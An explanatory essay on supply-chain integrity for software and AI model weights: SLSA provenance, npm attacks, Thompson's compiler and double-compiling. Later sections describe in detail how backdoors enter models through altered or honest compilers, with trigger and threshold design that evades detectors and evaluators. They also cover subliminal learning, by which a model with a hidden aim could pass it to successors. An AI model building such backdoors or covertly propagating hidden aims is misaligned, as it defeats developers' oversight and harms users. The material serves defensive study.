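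Customers of a hosted model can't see any of this, because they have no file to hash. The company could publish the hash of the approved weights, but customers would have to take its word that the servers had loaded them. Publishing the hash would still help, because it would commit the company to a particular file. An inspector with access to the servers, or an employee who suspected a swap, could compare the weights in use with a hash that the company could no longer quietly change.

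## SLSA: what build provenance proves and what it assumes about insiders

A provenance record can show how a company made a file, whereas a published hash only commits the company to that file. SLSA sets out what the record should contain, how well a build platform should protect it, and how a user should check it.

SLSA's guidance on checking packages assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry, but who can't write to the source repository and has no insider access to any trusted system. Some engineers at an AI company will have both the write access and the insider access that this attacker lacks. How much SLSA protects against them depends on which systems they can administer.

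### Build levels and source levels

SLSA version 1.2 rates builds and source code separately. The build levels indicate how far a user can rely on the provenance record:

- At level 1, the platform produces a record, possibly without a signature. It helps to catch mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository, but it is trivial to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform, rather than a developer's own computer, writes and signs the record. Forging it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. The specification's authors expect this to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.
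- At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from each other. Every build starts in a fresh environment, no build can plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, and the project's own build steps can't reach the key that signs the record. SolarWinds' old build server, which kept its disk between builds, would not have qualified.

Source level 1 requires version control, a system that stores every revision of the code. At level 2, nobody can rewrite the history, and the service that hosts the repository issues signed records of who changed what and when. Level 3 adds rules that the organization chooses and the host continuously enforces, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on protected branches, which are typically the lines of development that releases come from.

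A SLSA level covers one artifact and not the libraries inside it, so an installer at build level 3 can contain packages with no provenance. SLSA defines levels this way because otherwise nobody could reach one until all their suppliers had. To catch an attack like the one on event-stream, a user has to repeat the check for each dependency.

### One installer and its record

Suppose the developers of the photograph program release version 2.4. They mark the reviewed commit with a tag, which is a name that should never move to another commit. A build platform then produces the installer. The provenance record contains the installer's hash, the platform's identity, the type of build, and every input the developers chose: the repository, the tag and the build instructions file. It may also list the exact commit, the libraries the build fetched, and the build's start and finish times. Even at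 level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing the libraries.

The platform's *control plane*, the part that starts and supervises builds, writes and signs this record. The developers' own build steps run in a separate environment and can't alter the record, except that they may report the hash of the finished file. If a malicious build reported the genuine installer's hash as that of its own output, it would only create a record linking that installer to the wrong repository, and a user's software would reject that record.

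The user's software needs, in advance, a list of trusted build platforms, with each platform's public key and the highest level it accepts from that platform. It also needs the *expectations* for this program, meaning the official repository, the usual platform and build instructions, and the inputs that a normal release has. The software checks the signature, compares the installer's hash with the one in the record, looks up the platform's level, and compares the record's other entries with the expectations. It should reject any input it doesn't recognize.

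The genuine version 2.4 passes. These alterations don't:

| What someone does | Why the check fails |
|---|---|
| Replaces the installer after the build | Its hash differs from the one in the record |
| Edits the record to match the replacement | The signature is no longer valid |
| Builds from a copy of the repository with extra code | The record contains the wrong repository |
| Builds from an unreviewed experimental branch | The branch or tag isn't an expected one |
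| Adds a compiler option that disables a login check | The record contains an unexpected input |
| Builds on a personal laptop | The platform isn't on the trusted list |
| Uploads an installer with no record | There is nothing to check |

Codecov's altered script belongs in the last row, because the attacker uploaded it straight to storage.

Some harmful changes pass provenance verification, including a malicious commit on the official branch and a compromised library whose own provenance nobody checks. An administrator of the build platform can alter a build in progress and let the control plane sign the provenance as usual. Anyone who can edit the expectations that provenance is checked against can add a second repository to them. To prevent this, SLSA requires some form of authorization for such edits, such as approval by two people.

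The expectations can come from the developers or from the source repository. A user can also accept the first version of a package and treat any later difference as suspicious. The Python registry, PyPI, now helps users do this. According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), it displays a warning when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version, or when a project stops providing attestations. A harmless name change can also trigger the warning. Because this method uses the first release as the standard for all later ones, it offers no protection if the first release was malicious.

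Expectations have to identify a repository by something that can't pass to a new owner. npm's recent publishing flaw arose because npm compared only the repository's name. Help Net Security reports that GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and already included that number in the identity token it issued for publishing, but npm didn't check the number.

### Contributors, second accounts and robots

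SLSA covers a single malicious contributor thoroughly. At source level 4, this person needs someone else to approve their changes. Approval applies to the final version, so a contributor who edits a change after a colleague has approved it must get it approved again. Version 0.1 of SLSA left out this rule on the grounds that the lost productivity outweighed the benefit. Approval for one branch or repository doesn't carry over to another. The hosting service must also show text changes in readable form. For other files, it should offer something a reviewer can understand, such as a picture or the file's own provenance. A reviewer of the XZ test files would have learned more from a record of how Tan made them than from their contents.

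One person with two accounts could still approve their own change. SLSA makes the project responsible for preventing this, but it allows pseudonymous contributors and doesn't require projects to identify them. A volunteer project may be unable to tell whether two pseudonyms belong to different people. A company can check this much more easily because it knows its employees.

Robot accounts are a harder problem for a company. Software uses them to make routine changes, such as updating a library. SLSA's threat list requires two people to review even changes submitted by a robot. But the requirements for source level 4 allow an organization to permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as GitHub's Dependabot. SLSA version 0.1 had already raised the question of whether reviewing every robot's changes was practical.

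The exemption seems reasonable if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code, a condition in SLSA's definition of a trusted robot. An engineer who can read the robot's access key, or change its program without review, can use the robot to get around two-person review.

### Administrators and the threats SLSA leaves out

A repository's administrator can switch off the review rule, push a change, and switch the rule back on. SLSA partly addresses this by counting a rule only from the revision at which it took effect and restarting the count after any lapse, so the signed source records should show the gap. This works only if the hosting service records the lapse honestly.

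The hosting service and the build platform have their own administrators. In one of SLSA's examples, an employee of a hosting service sends altered source code to a single build platform and the normal code to everyone else. In another, an engineer who has access to build machines for emergency repairs modifies a build in progress. SLSA's solution in both cases is for users to accept a platform's records only if they trust its controls on administrators, such as approval by a second person and logs of their actions.

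The specification suggests questions for judging those controls, including how an employee could influence a build, roughly how many employees have such access, and what would detect or prevent misuse. A platform's operator can answer them itself or hire an auditor. If it assesses itself, it should publish its evidence, but evidence for an outside auditor can stay private.

SLSA's build level 3 protects against developers who use the build platform, but not against the people who run it. This is why the level's description includes insiders among the threats it prevents, while the guidance for verifiers warns that it doesn't cover a malicious insider who compromises the platform itself.

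SLSA doesn't currently address two colleagues who conspire, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a harmful change written to look innocent. An organization can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but according to the specification, the returns will probably diminish. Version 0.1 cites a case in which a researcher deliberately submitted flawed changes to the Linux kernel, and two-person review caught most but not all of the flaws.

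SLSA does not cover malicious producers. Users can take some reassurance if the code is public and many people read it, or if harming them would bring the organization legal trouble or damage its reputation. Customers of a closed AI model can rely only on those legal and reputational risks.

Version 0.1 promised much more, saying in its summary of level 4, then the top level, that "insider threats are ruled out", even though the same document put conspiring colleagues, deceived reviewers, careless approval and malicious producers out of scope. Version 1.2 makes the more modest claim that source level 4 makes malicious changes harder to introduce.

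SLSA version 0.1 had stricter rules for administrators than version 1.2 does. At its top level, physical and remote access to every trusted system had to be rare, logged and approved by several people, and an administrator needed a second administrator's approval to override one of SLSA's guarantees. Version 1.2, which claims less about insiders, mentions most of these rules only as a possible basis for future requirements.

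### The TanStack attack

An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack web programming packages on npm between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The malicious versions had valid provenance attestations with the correct repository, release workflow and branch.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* summarizes the project's own account. The attacker made a renamed copy of one TanStack repository and proposed a harmless-looking change. One of the project's automated workflows ran code from outsiders' proposals with the main repository's privileges, which let the attacker's code put altered files into a cache that other workflows shared. The next day, after the maintainers merged some unrelated changes, the release workflow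 loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code.

GitHub gives such a workflow a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts as permission to publish. The attacker's code read the token from the build machine's memory and published the packages directly. Nobody had stolen an npm token, and NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, the US government's record of the flaw, notes that the attacker hadn't modified the publishing workflow either.

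When a developer installed one of the packages, the malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and other systems. It then looked for npm packages that the victim maintained and tried to republish them with the same malware. SLSA's maintainers say the malware reached more than 170 packages, including some published under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. According to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), the attack was apparently part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which the security company Socket dates from 29 April and suspects is run by a group known as TeamPCP.

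An outside researcher discovered the packages after about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring had not sent an alert, and the project admitted that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malware ran on the company's build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first malicious versions appeared. The company replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. On 14 May an attacker made a malicious commit through an automated account called grafana-delivery-bot, then copied all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered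 to users. If the bot had been exempt from review on a branch used for releases, the stolen credential could have been enough to change that code.

### Whether build level 3 would have stopped it

Several press reports said that the malicious packages had valid attestations at SLSA build level 3. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. At that level, the platform doesn't have to isolate builds or keep the signing identity away from the build steps. The maintainers argue that a level 3 platform, which must do both, would have prevented the cache poisoning that this attack relied on.

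The argument is convincing for this route, because both the altered cache and the stolen token break explicit level 3 rules. But demanding level 3 that day would hardly have helped TanStack's users. The level comes from the user's own list of trusted platforms, and software that listed npm's usual build platform at level 2 would have rejected TanStack's genuine releases along with the malicious ones. The project had to change its build process before users could usefully demand level 3.

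The maintainers' claim is narrow, and they also listed problems that SLSA can't solve alone. The workflow setting that let an outsider's code run with the repository's privileges is outside SLSA's scope. Attackers have exploited the same mistake in other ways, including to steal publishing credentials, so this attacker might have found another route even if level 3 had blocked the cache. The malicious release would have passed a check for the expected builder, repository and workflow. It would probably have passed checks on the source too, because the malicious code entered through the cache and was never in the official source.

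The maintainers identify a signal that everyone missed. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed, yet new versions appeared on npm while they were running. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run succeeded. Comparing run results with the versions published on npm would have exposed this attack within minutes, but a more careful attacker wouldn't have broken the tests. A clean rebuild elsewhere would have been a better check because it wouldn't have used the poisoned cache.

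npm's staged publishing, the approval queue that GitHub introduced eleven days after the attack, might also have helped. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, explains that a project can restrict its release workflow to submitting versions for approval. With that restriction, TanStack's stolen token could only have put 84 versions in a queue. The maintainers would probably have wondered where they came from.

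Moving to level 3 also changes whom a project has to trust. On GitHub, developers currently reach this level by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This shifts some power over the build from the project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow.

### Attacks through the official source

Attackers have since published malicious packages with valid provenance without poisoning a cache. In July 2026 an attacker gained push access to repositories of AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing messaging systems, then added malicious commits and let the project's real release workflow publish the result. The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026) quotes a researcher who points out that the attestations proved only that the authorized workflow had produced the packages.

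On 4 August someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads. They pushed malicious code to the main branch and made a release. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the worm spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours. Its author complains that people had begun to treat evidence of where a package came from as evidence of good intent.

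In a smaller attack in September, an intruder altered the release process before publishing a malicious version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes findings by the security company CloudSEK. Someone with access to a maintainer's account changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The malicious version was the latest release for 35 minutes. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes what triggers a release.

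Build level 3 would have made no difference in these three cases, because the platforms correctly built malicious source. The relevant defence is Source level 4, which would have required a second trusted person to approve the commits, unless the intruder could disable the rule or use a robot exempt from it. Users would also have needed software that required evidence of the review, since build provenance doesn't include that evidence.

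The records still had some value after the attacks. The September package's attestation remains in a public log and identifies the attacker's commit, so an investigator can establish which source produced the malicious package even if someone deletes the package from the registry.

### Using SLSA inside an AI company

SLSA is meant partly for use within a single organization, and its definition of an artifact covers any file. An AI company could use it for the step that converts evaluated weights into the file its servers load. If a reviewed script did the conversion on the company's build platform, the provenance record would contain the hash of the converted file, the location of the script, and the hash of the checkpoint that evaluators tested. Servers would refuse any file without a matching record. The company should make the checkpoint's hash a required input with an expected value,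 because SLSA doesn't guarantee that the record lists everything else the build fetched.

SLSA's assumptions hold well for a researcher who can use this platform but not administer it, because that researcher has few ways to substitute altered weights. Weights from the researcher's own machine have no record, and converting a different checkpoint produces a record with the wrong hash. Changing the script requires a colleague's approval.

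SLSA's guarantees don't hold for the people who run the system. A platform administrator could replace the weights during conversion, and the record would look normal. Someone who maintains the expectations could add the hash of an altered checkpoint. Whoever operates the check on the servers could turn it off. SLSA leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust the platform's administrators, but here the verifier's staff may be judging close colleagues or themselves.

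Separate teams and two-person review would help here, as they would with a record of approved hashes, if no administrator can grant themselves another team's access. It would also help if the company adopted SLSA version 0.1's rules that access to the machines be rare, logged and approved by several people. An administrator acting alone would then find tampering much harder, though two people working together could still succeed.

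The build platform might also send part of the conversion to a separate cluster, since large models often need specialized chips. Build level 3 doesn't forbid this. SLSA's guidance says that if the platform writes the record and only calls another machine for individual tasks, the level's requirements don't apply to that machine. An administrator of the cluster could therefore return altered weights, and the platform would correctly record their hash. To prevent this, the company has to treat the cluster as part of the platform and apply the same isolation and access rules to it.

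An outside verifier would make some of these changes visible. It could hold its own copy of the expectations and the platform's public key, and the company would have to submit every change to it, so an engineer could no longer quietly add an altered checkpoint to the approved list. Sending each record to an outside log would also protect it from later changes. The company could do this without revealing its source code or weights, because SLSA has a format for a signed summary stating that an artifact passed certain checks without giving the details.

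But the outside verifier would still accept a false record signed with the platform's real key. To reduce this risk, the verifier would have to repeat the conversion on its own machines or examine how the company controls its platform administrators. It would still need evidence of what the servers had loaded.

If the company's leadership approved an altered model through the proper procedure, the record would show no violation. The outside verifier would still know that the approved file had changed and when, and evaluators could ask to test the new one.

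## Compromised compilers and the tools that build and run models

A build platform with honest administrators will still produce harmful programs if its compiler is harmful, and a second build with the same compiler won't reveal the problem. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that even if a company reads the compiler's source code and recompiles it, the result can be another harmful compiler.

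### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained the attack in steps. He first changed a C compiler to recognize the source code of login, the Unix program that checks passwords. Whenever the compiler processed login, it added instructions that made the program accept one extra password, which Thompson knew. Someone who read login's source would find nothing wrong, but the addition was still plainly visible in the compiler's source.

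Thompson next removed the backdoor code from the compiler's source too. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson added more code, which recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the result. He could then compile the altered source once, install the result as the standard compiler, and restore the original source. After that, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another compiler with both additions, which would put the backdoor into login.

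The inserted code has to include a complete copy of itself so that the next compiler can also pass it on. Thompson compared this to the student puzzle of writing a program that prints its own source. He also pointed out that compilers already inherit harmless details in a similar way. To make a C compiler accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's code number, 11, in the compiler's source and compiles it. Once that compiler is installed, the source can define "\v" as "\v" because the compiler already translates it to 11, which leaves the number only in the compiled program.

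In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), Russ Cox describes asking Thompson for the code and running it in a simulator of 1970s Unix. He was surprised that it was only 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918, which did not change when he recompiled it from clean source.

Thompson had tried the attack on colleagues in about 1975. Another Unix group copied the altered compiler, and the group's login program acquired the backdoor. The group became suspicious because a bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. They eventually broke the copying mechanism and got a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never found out what was wrong.

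Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system, but couldn't identify the document. It was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). Multics' compiler for the language PL/1 was itself written in PL/1, as was most of the system's most privileged code. Karger and Schell observed that an altered compiler could insert a backdoor whenever it compiled privileged code, and that the alteration would survive recompiling the compiler. They thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as the simpler backdoors they had priced at under $4,000, and that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times those prices a small expense.

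An attacker who alters a development tool doesn't need Thompson's self-copying step. In the 2015 attack called XcodeGhost, someone posted altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, on Chinese file-sharing services. Many developers in China used them because downloads from Apple were slow. The altered Xcode added code to the apps it built, including a version of WeChat, and this code sent information about users' phones to a remote server. The developers' own source was clean, they signed their apps as usual, and the apps passed Apple's review. Developers could remove the added code by rebuilding their apps with a genuine copy of Xcode, and they could have prevented the attack by checking Apple's signature on the download. Thompson's compiler would have been harder to remove, because the official copy was itself altered.

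### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested a test for Thompson's attack in a short post in 1998. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) developed the test into a complete method with a formal proof.

Suppose a company suspects its compiler, A, and has the source code that A supposedly came from. It also has an unrelated compiler, T, for the same language. The company does the following:

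1. It compiles A's source with T and calls the result B.
2. It compiles A's source again, this time with B.
3. It compiles A's source with A itself.
4. It compares the outputs of steps 2 and 3 bit for bit.

If c(s, X) stands for the result of compiling source s with compiler X, the test is whether c(s, c(s, T)) = c(s, A).

A and B are translations of the same source, so they should behave identically even though different compilers gave them different machine code. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2+2. Two compilers will turn it into different files, but both must print 4. A and B each output another program, so if they are faithful translations, they must output the same one.

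If A contains Thompson's additions, it will insert them into the output of step 3. The output of step 2 won't contain them, because A wasn't used to produce it, so the comparison will fail.

Wheeler also recommends rebuilding the compiler by its official process and checking that the result matches the copy in use. A match proves little by itself, since Thompson's compiler would pass, but a mismatch shows that the company doesn't fully control its own build. If an older compiler with different source produced A, the company has to use that older source in step 1.

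The test requires the compiler that the source describes to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Most compilers are, or can be made so by removing timestamps and fixing any random seed. T can be slow, produce code for another type of processor, or even be non-deterministic, but it must interpret the language the way A's source expects.

T also must not contain a trap that recognizes A's source and makes the matching change. T could be malicious in other ways without affecting the result. The company can choose T after any attack, write its own, or keep its choice secret, so an attacker would have trouble preparing for it. The company also has to trust the computers that run the test and the program that compares the files.

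Wheeler argues that if the company used T for everything, it would depend entirely on T and have no check on it. T could also be too slow for daily use.

A match in diverse double-compiling shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but the source may still be harmful. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls into the programs it compiled to report usage data. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't normally detect that. Somebody still has to read the source, though this is much easier than reading machine code.

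### Wheeler's tests and bootstrappable builds

Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, and the files did not match. After much work, he traced the mismatch to two harmless causes. One was a bug in how tcc converted certain numbers. The other was that tcc stored a ten-byte number in a twelve-byte space and left the last two bytes unset, so their contents depended on the environment. Once he fixed both, the files were identical.

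He then tested two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one corrupted, that another researcher had written to demonstrate Thompson's attack. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the clean compiler but differed from the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which no legitimate compiler should contain.

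The largest test was on the C compiler in GCC, a collection of compilers that most Linux systems use. Wheeler couldn't use the copy in the Fedora distribution, because Fedora had not recorded everything needed to recreate it, so he built his own. He used Intel's compiler as T and chose version 3.0.4 of GCC partly because Intel's compiler couldn't compile three newer versions. He reports that the method worked, but he left the assembler, the linker and the operating system out of the test, so it could have missed a trap in any of them.

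*Bootstrappable builds* reduce reliance on precompiled compilers. Developers start with a program small enough for a person to check every byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they can build a modern compiler. In 2023 the Guix distribution's developers announced that they could build its packages from a starting program of 357 bytes, though they still needed some prebuilt software to run the steps. Helsing's *Trusting trust*, on the defence company's engineering blog, describes a similar chain for the package manager Nix that begins with an audited program of 256 bytes. The process runs on a copy of Nix built with an ordinary compiler, and the last step rebuilds Nix with the trusted tools.

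The developers of Go, a programming language, use the simpler rule of building each version of the Go compiler with an earlier one, going back to version 1.4, which was written in C. Cox explains that the compiler therefore never has to compile itself, so a backdoor cannot persist without appearing in some version's source. Anyone repeating these builds still needs a C compiler they trust for the first step.

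These methods don't cover the processor. Thompson warned that a backdoor in a processor's microcode, its lowest level of instructions, would be almost impossible to detect. This is probably a remote concern for most organizations. Cox notes that there are much easier ways to attack a supply chain than Thompson's, and that hardly anyone checks whether the programs they install match their source.

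### A backdoor from the model compiler

AI developers also use *model compilers*, which translate a trained model into fast machine code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that TVM, a widely used model compiler, could be altered to add a backdoor to the models it compiled. The backdoor checked each input for a trigger and, if it found one, replaced the model's answer with the attacker's. It wasn't in the training data or the weights, so hashing either would not have revealed it.

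One trigger was the spacing of the word "and". A model that detects harmful content flagged a threat to blow up buses and trains, but did not flag a similar text whose "and"s were spaced in the chosen pattern. That pattern appeared nowhere in Wikipedia. The scheme allowed 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, spacing patterns, and a defender who knew the scheme could perhaps try them all. The image trigger was a barely visible change to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colour channels. It allowed 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to try.

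Both backdoors worked every time and left the accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with a tool that makes machine code more readable. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. They concluded that finding such a backdoor is generally impractical without already knowing exactly what to look for.

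An attacker could distribute a compiled model that contains a backdoor, distribute an altered compiler, or hide the backdoor in code contributed to an existing compiler project, such as code that supports a new chip. An engineer inside an AI company could do the same with the company's own tools. The code that adapts a model to a new chip is long and specialized, so a colleague might approve it after checking only that it works. Every model the company compiled afterwards could then contain the backdoor, including models the engineer did not help train.

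The software that runs a model can also change it. Karger and Schell described startup code that inserts a backdoor each time a computer starts, and the program that loads weights onto a server could similarly insert one into a model. Clifford and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with some control of the operating system altered a model's weights in memory. The backdoor worked about 96% of the time.

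Clifford and colleagues considered several defences. Running the model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input, would disturb the trigger and might expose a conflicting answer. However, this doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that withstands the noise. Signing the compiled model would only show who had signed it. They concluded that developers need provenance for the whole process, including the compiler.

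This seems right, and the software methods help because a model compiler is an ordinary program. A company can review the model compiler's source, build it with a C++ compiler that has passed Wheeler's test, and list the model compiler's hash in the provenance of every model it converts. Repeating a deterministic conversion with a clean copy of the compiler would have exposed the altered TVM.

### A backdoor that an honest compiler activates

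*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a model built to behave normally until an official, unmodified compiler processes it. Repeating the conversion would not expose this attack.

The attack uses rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a+b)+c can differ in its last digits from a+(b+c), and model compilers regroup calculations to make them faster. In one small example, a compiler replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is equal on paper but can give a slightly different result on a computer. Chen and colleagues ran 100 test images through each of several models before and after compiling them. The outputs always differed, but by less than a millionth, and the predicted label never changed.

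To turn such a difference into a backdoor, they chose an early point in the model where a value has an effect only if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a picture with the trigger produces a value of 0.5000001 there before compilation and 0.5000003 afterwards. The attacker sets the threshold at 0.5000002 and keeps the value for ordinary pictures below it in both versions. Then only the compiled model passes a signal to the later layers, and only when the picture contains the trigger. The attacker trains those layers to give a chosen label when they receive the signal and the correct label when they don't.

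Chen and colleagues tested this on six image models with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance would, and four backdoor detectors rated the models no more suspicious than clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced that label between 96.6% and 100% of the time. On pictures without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models gave the same label more than 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked on small language models that classify text.

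In another test, the backdoor targeted a single combination of compiler and hardware. It worked 99.79% of the time on that combination and no better than chance on five others. An evaluator could test the model on all five, even with the trigger, and miss the backdoor.

These models were tiny compared with current AI assistants, and each only had to choose a label. It is unclear how well the method would work on a large model that writes long answers. The attacker also has to predict how the victim will compile the model, although some of the backdoors worked on combinations of compiler and chip they weren't designed for. An insider would know which compiler and chips the company uses and could test the attack on them in advance.

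The company would have the weights it had reviewed, an uncompromised compiler and an accurate provenance record. A second team repeating the conversion would get the same backdoored file, because the harmful part would already be in the input, as it was with the XZ archive. Evaluators therefore need to test the compiled model on the hardware that customers will use. Even then, they would hit the trigger only by luck, and methods that trace a model's answer backwards through its layers often can't run on a compiled model, because the compiler has removed the functions they need.

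### When honest outputs differ

Wheeler's test is powerful because any difference is a reason to investigate. When tcc left two bytes unset, he could find the cause and correct it. A company that runs one model through two different model compilers can't investigate every difference, because almost every output will differ slightly even if neither compiler has been tampered with. It has to choose a tolerance, perhaps one part in 100,000, and accept any smaller difference.

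A tolerance for numerical differences is a good test only if small differences have small effects. Chen and colleagues built a model in which a difference in the seventh decimal place determines the answer. Testers would find nothing wrong on ordinary inputs, and they could check triggered inputs only if they knew the trigger.

A defender could instead search for inputs on which the two versions disagree. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They looked for inputs on which a model scored two answers so closely that a rounding difference could change the result. They found such inputs in 31 of the models, with no sign that anyone had planted them. A company that found one in its own model would therefore have little evidence of tampering, though it might learn something from which answers the compiled version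 gave.

An exact comparison seems sensible wherever one is possible. The company can use the same compiler, version, settings and type of chip for two separate conversions, and require the results to match bit for bit. A different compiler is still useful as a looser second test, since it might reveal a large change that both conversions share.

### Models that train their successors

AI developers use existing models to write training examples, grade answers and filter data for new ones. A model with a hidden aim could in principle pass that aim on through this work, and such a model would be the closest parallel to Thompson's compiler. Even if a reviewer approved the training code and found nothing wrong in samples of the data, the new model could still acquire the aim and help train the next one.

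Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

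Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Another teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues filtered its numbers further, removing some with bad associations, such as 666. A reviewer who read all the training data would have seen only numbers, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of open-ended questions. Students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

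The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were built from different base models. For example, training a student based on Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by a version of GPT-4.1 nano did not give the student its teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof doesn't apply to models with different starting weights.

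This gives some support to using an unrelated model as a check. A company that suspects its current model could have an unrelated one write the training data for the successor, so that the current model's hidden signal could not reach the successor through that data. But this is like using Wheeler's compiler T for everything rather than only as a check. The company would depend on the unrelated model, which may come from a competitor and have its own hidden aims.

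A closer copy of Wheeler's method would train two successors, one on data from each model, and compare them. The parallel mostly fails, because two faithful translations of a compiler's source must produce identical output, but two models writing training data have no common source to translate. The successors would differ in many harmless ways, and the company could compare only their behaviour. That might reveal a general preference for owls, but it would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase.

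The failures of transfer between different base models also concern only signals hidden in innocent-looking data. A teacher could instead write documents whose readable content is harmful, and these could affect a student built on any base model. An unrelated model could help here by reading the data and flagging suspicious documents, since it is less likely to share the teacher's aim.

It can also be hard to tell whether two models are unrelated. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other, apparently because both started from the same initial weights, which their names don't reveal. A company that has kept records knows the history of its own models, but usually not the history of a competitor's. It could at least record which models wrote, graded or filtered the data for each new one. If it later found a hidden aim in one model, it would know which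 successors to examine and which older model to start again from.

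## Independent rebuilding of software packages and of converted models

SolarWinds' second build and Wheeler's compiler test both compare files bit for bit, so they work only if two untampered builds produce identical files. Most builds don't produce identical files unless someone has worked to make them do so.

### Making a build repeatable

*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) explains how developers remove the differences between builds. It draws on the experience of Debian, which has more than 30,000 packages.

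Dates cause by far the most trouble. Programs often include the date they were compiled, and documentation tools often print it. The best remedy is to leave the date out. If a file format requires one, the build can take it from a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Developers usually set this variable to the date of the last change to the source, so builds made at different times contain the same date.

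Compilers also record the folder where they found the source, so a build in /home/lamby differs from one in /home/zack. The GNU compiler now has an option that replaces the start of the path with a fixed one. Operating systems can list the files in a folder in any order, and a build that combines them in that order will vary between machines unless it sorts them first. ZIP and tar archives store each file's date and owner, which the build must set to fixed values. Some programs save unused bytes that contain whatever was in memory, as tcc did in Wheeler's first test.

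Rebuilders also need the tools used in the original build. Debian's build machines write a .buildinfo file that lists the source version, the versions of all the tools and libraries, and the hashes of the finished packages. A rebuilder installs those versions, repeats the build and compares the hashes. If the hashes differ, the program diffoscope unpacks both packages and displays the differences in readable form, which helps a developer distinguish a harmless change, such as a new build date, from a backdoor.

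### Debian's figures and its rule of May 2026

Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of its packages. According to *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the share rose to 67% within four months, after developers fixed a few packaging tools that many packages use.

Debian measures reproducibility in two ways. In a stress test, it builds each package twice in environments that differ as much as possible, with the second clock set 18 months ahead and the file order reversed. In one set of results from Reproducible Builds, which coordinates this work, 96.3% of packages in Debian's next release, forky, passed on ordinary PC processors. The test finds packages whose output changes with the build environment, but it doesn't examine the files that people download. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, takes the packages on Debian's public servers and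 tries to recreate them from their .buildinfo files.

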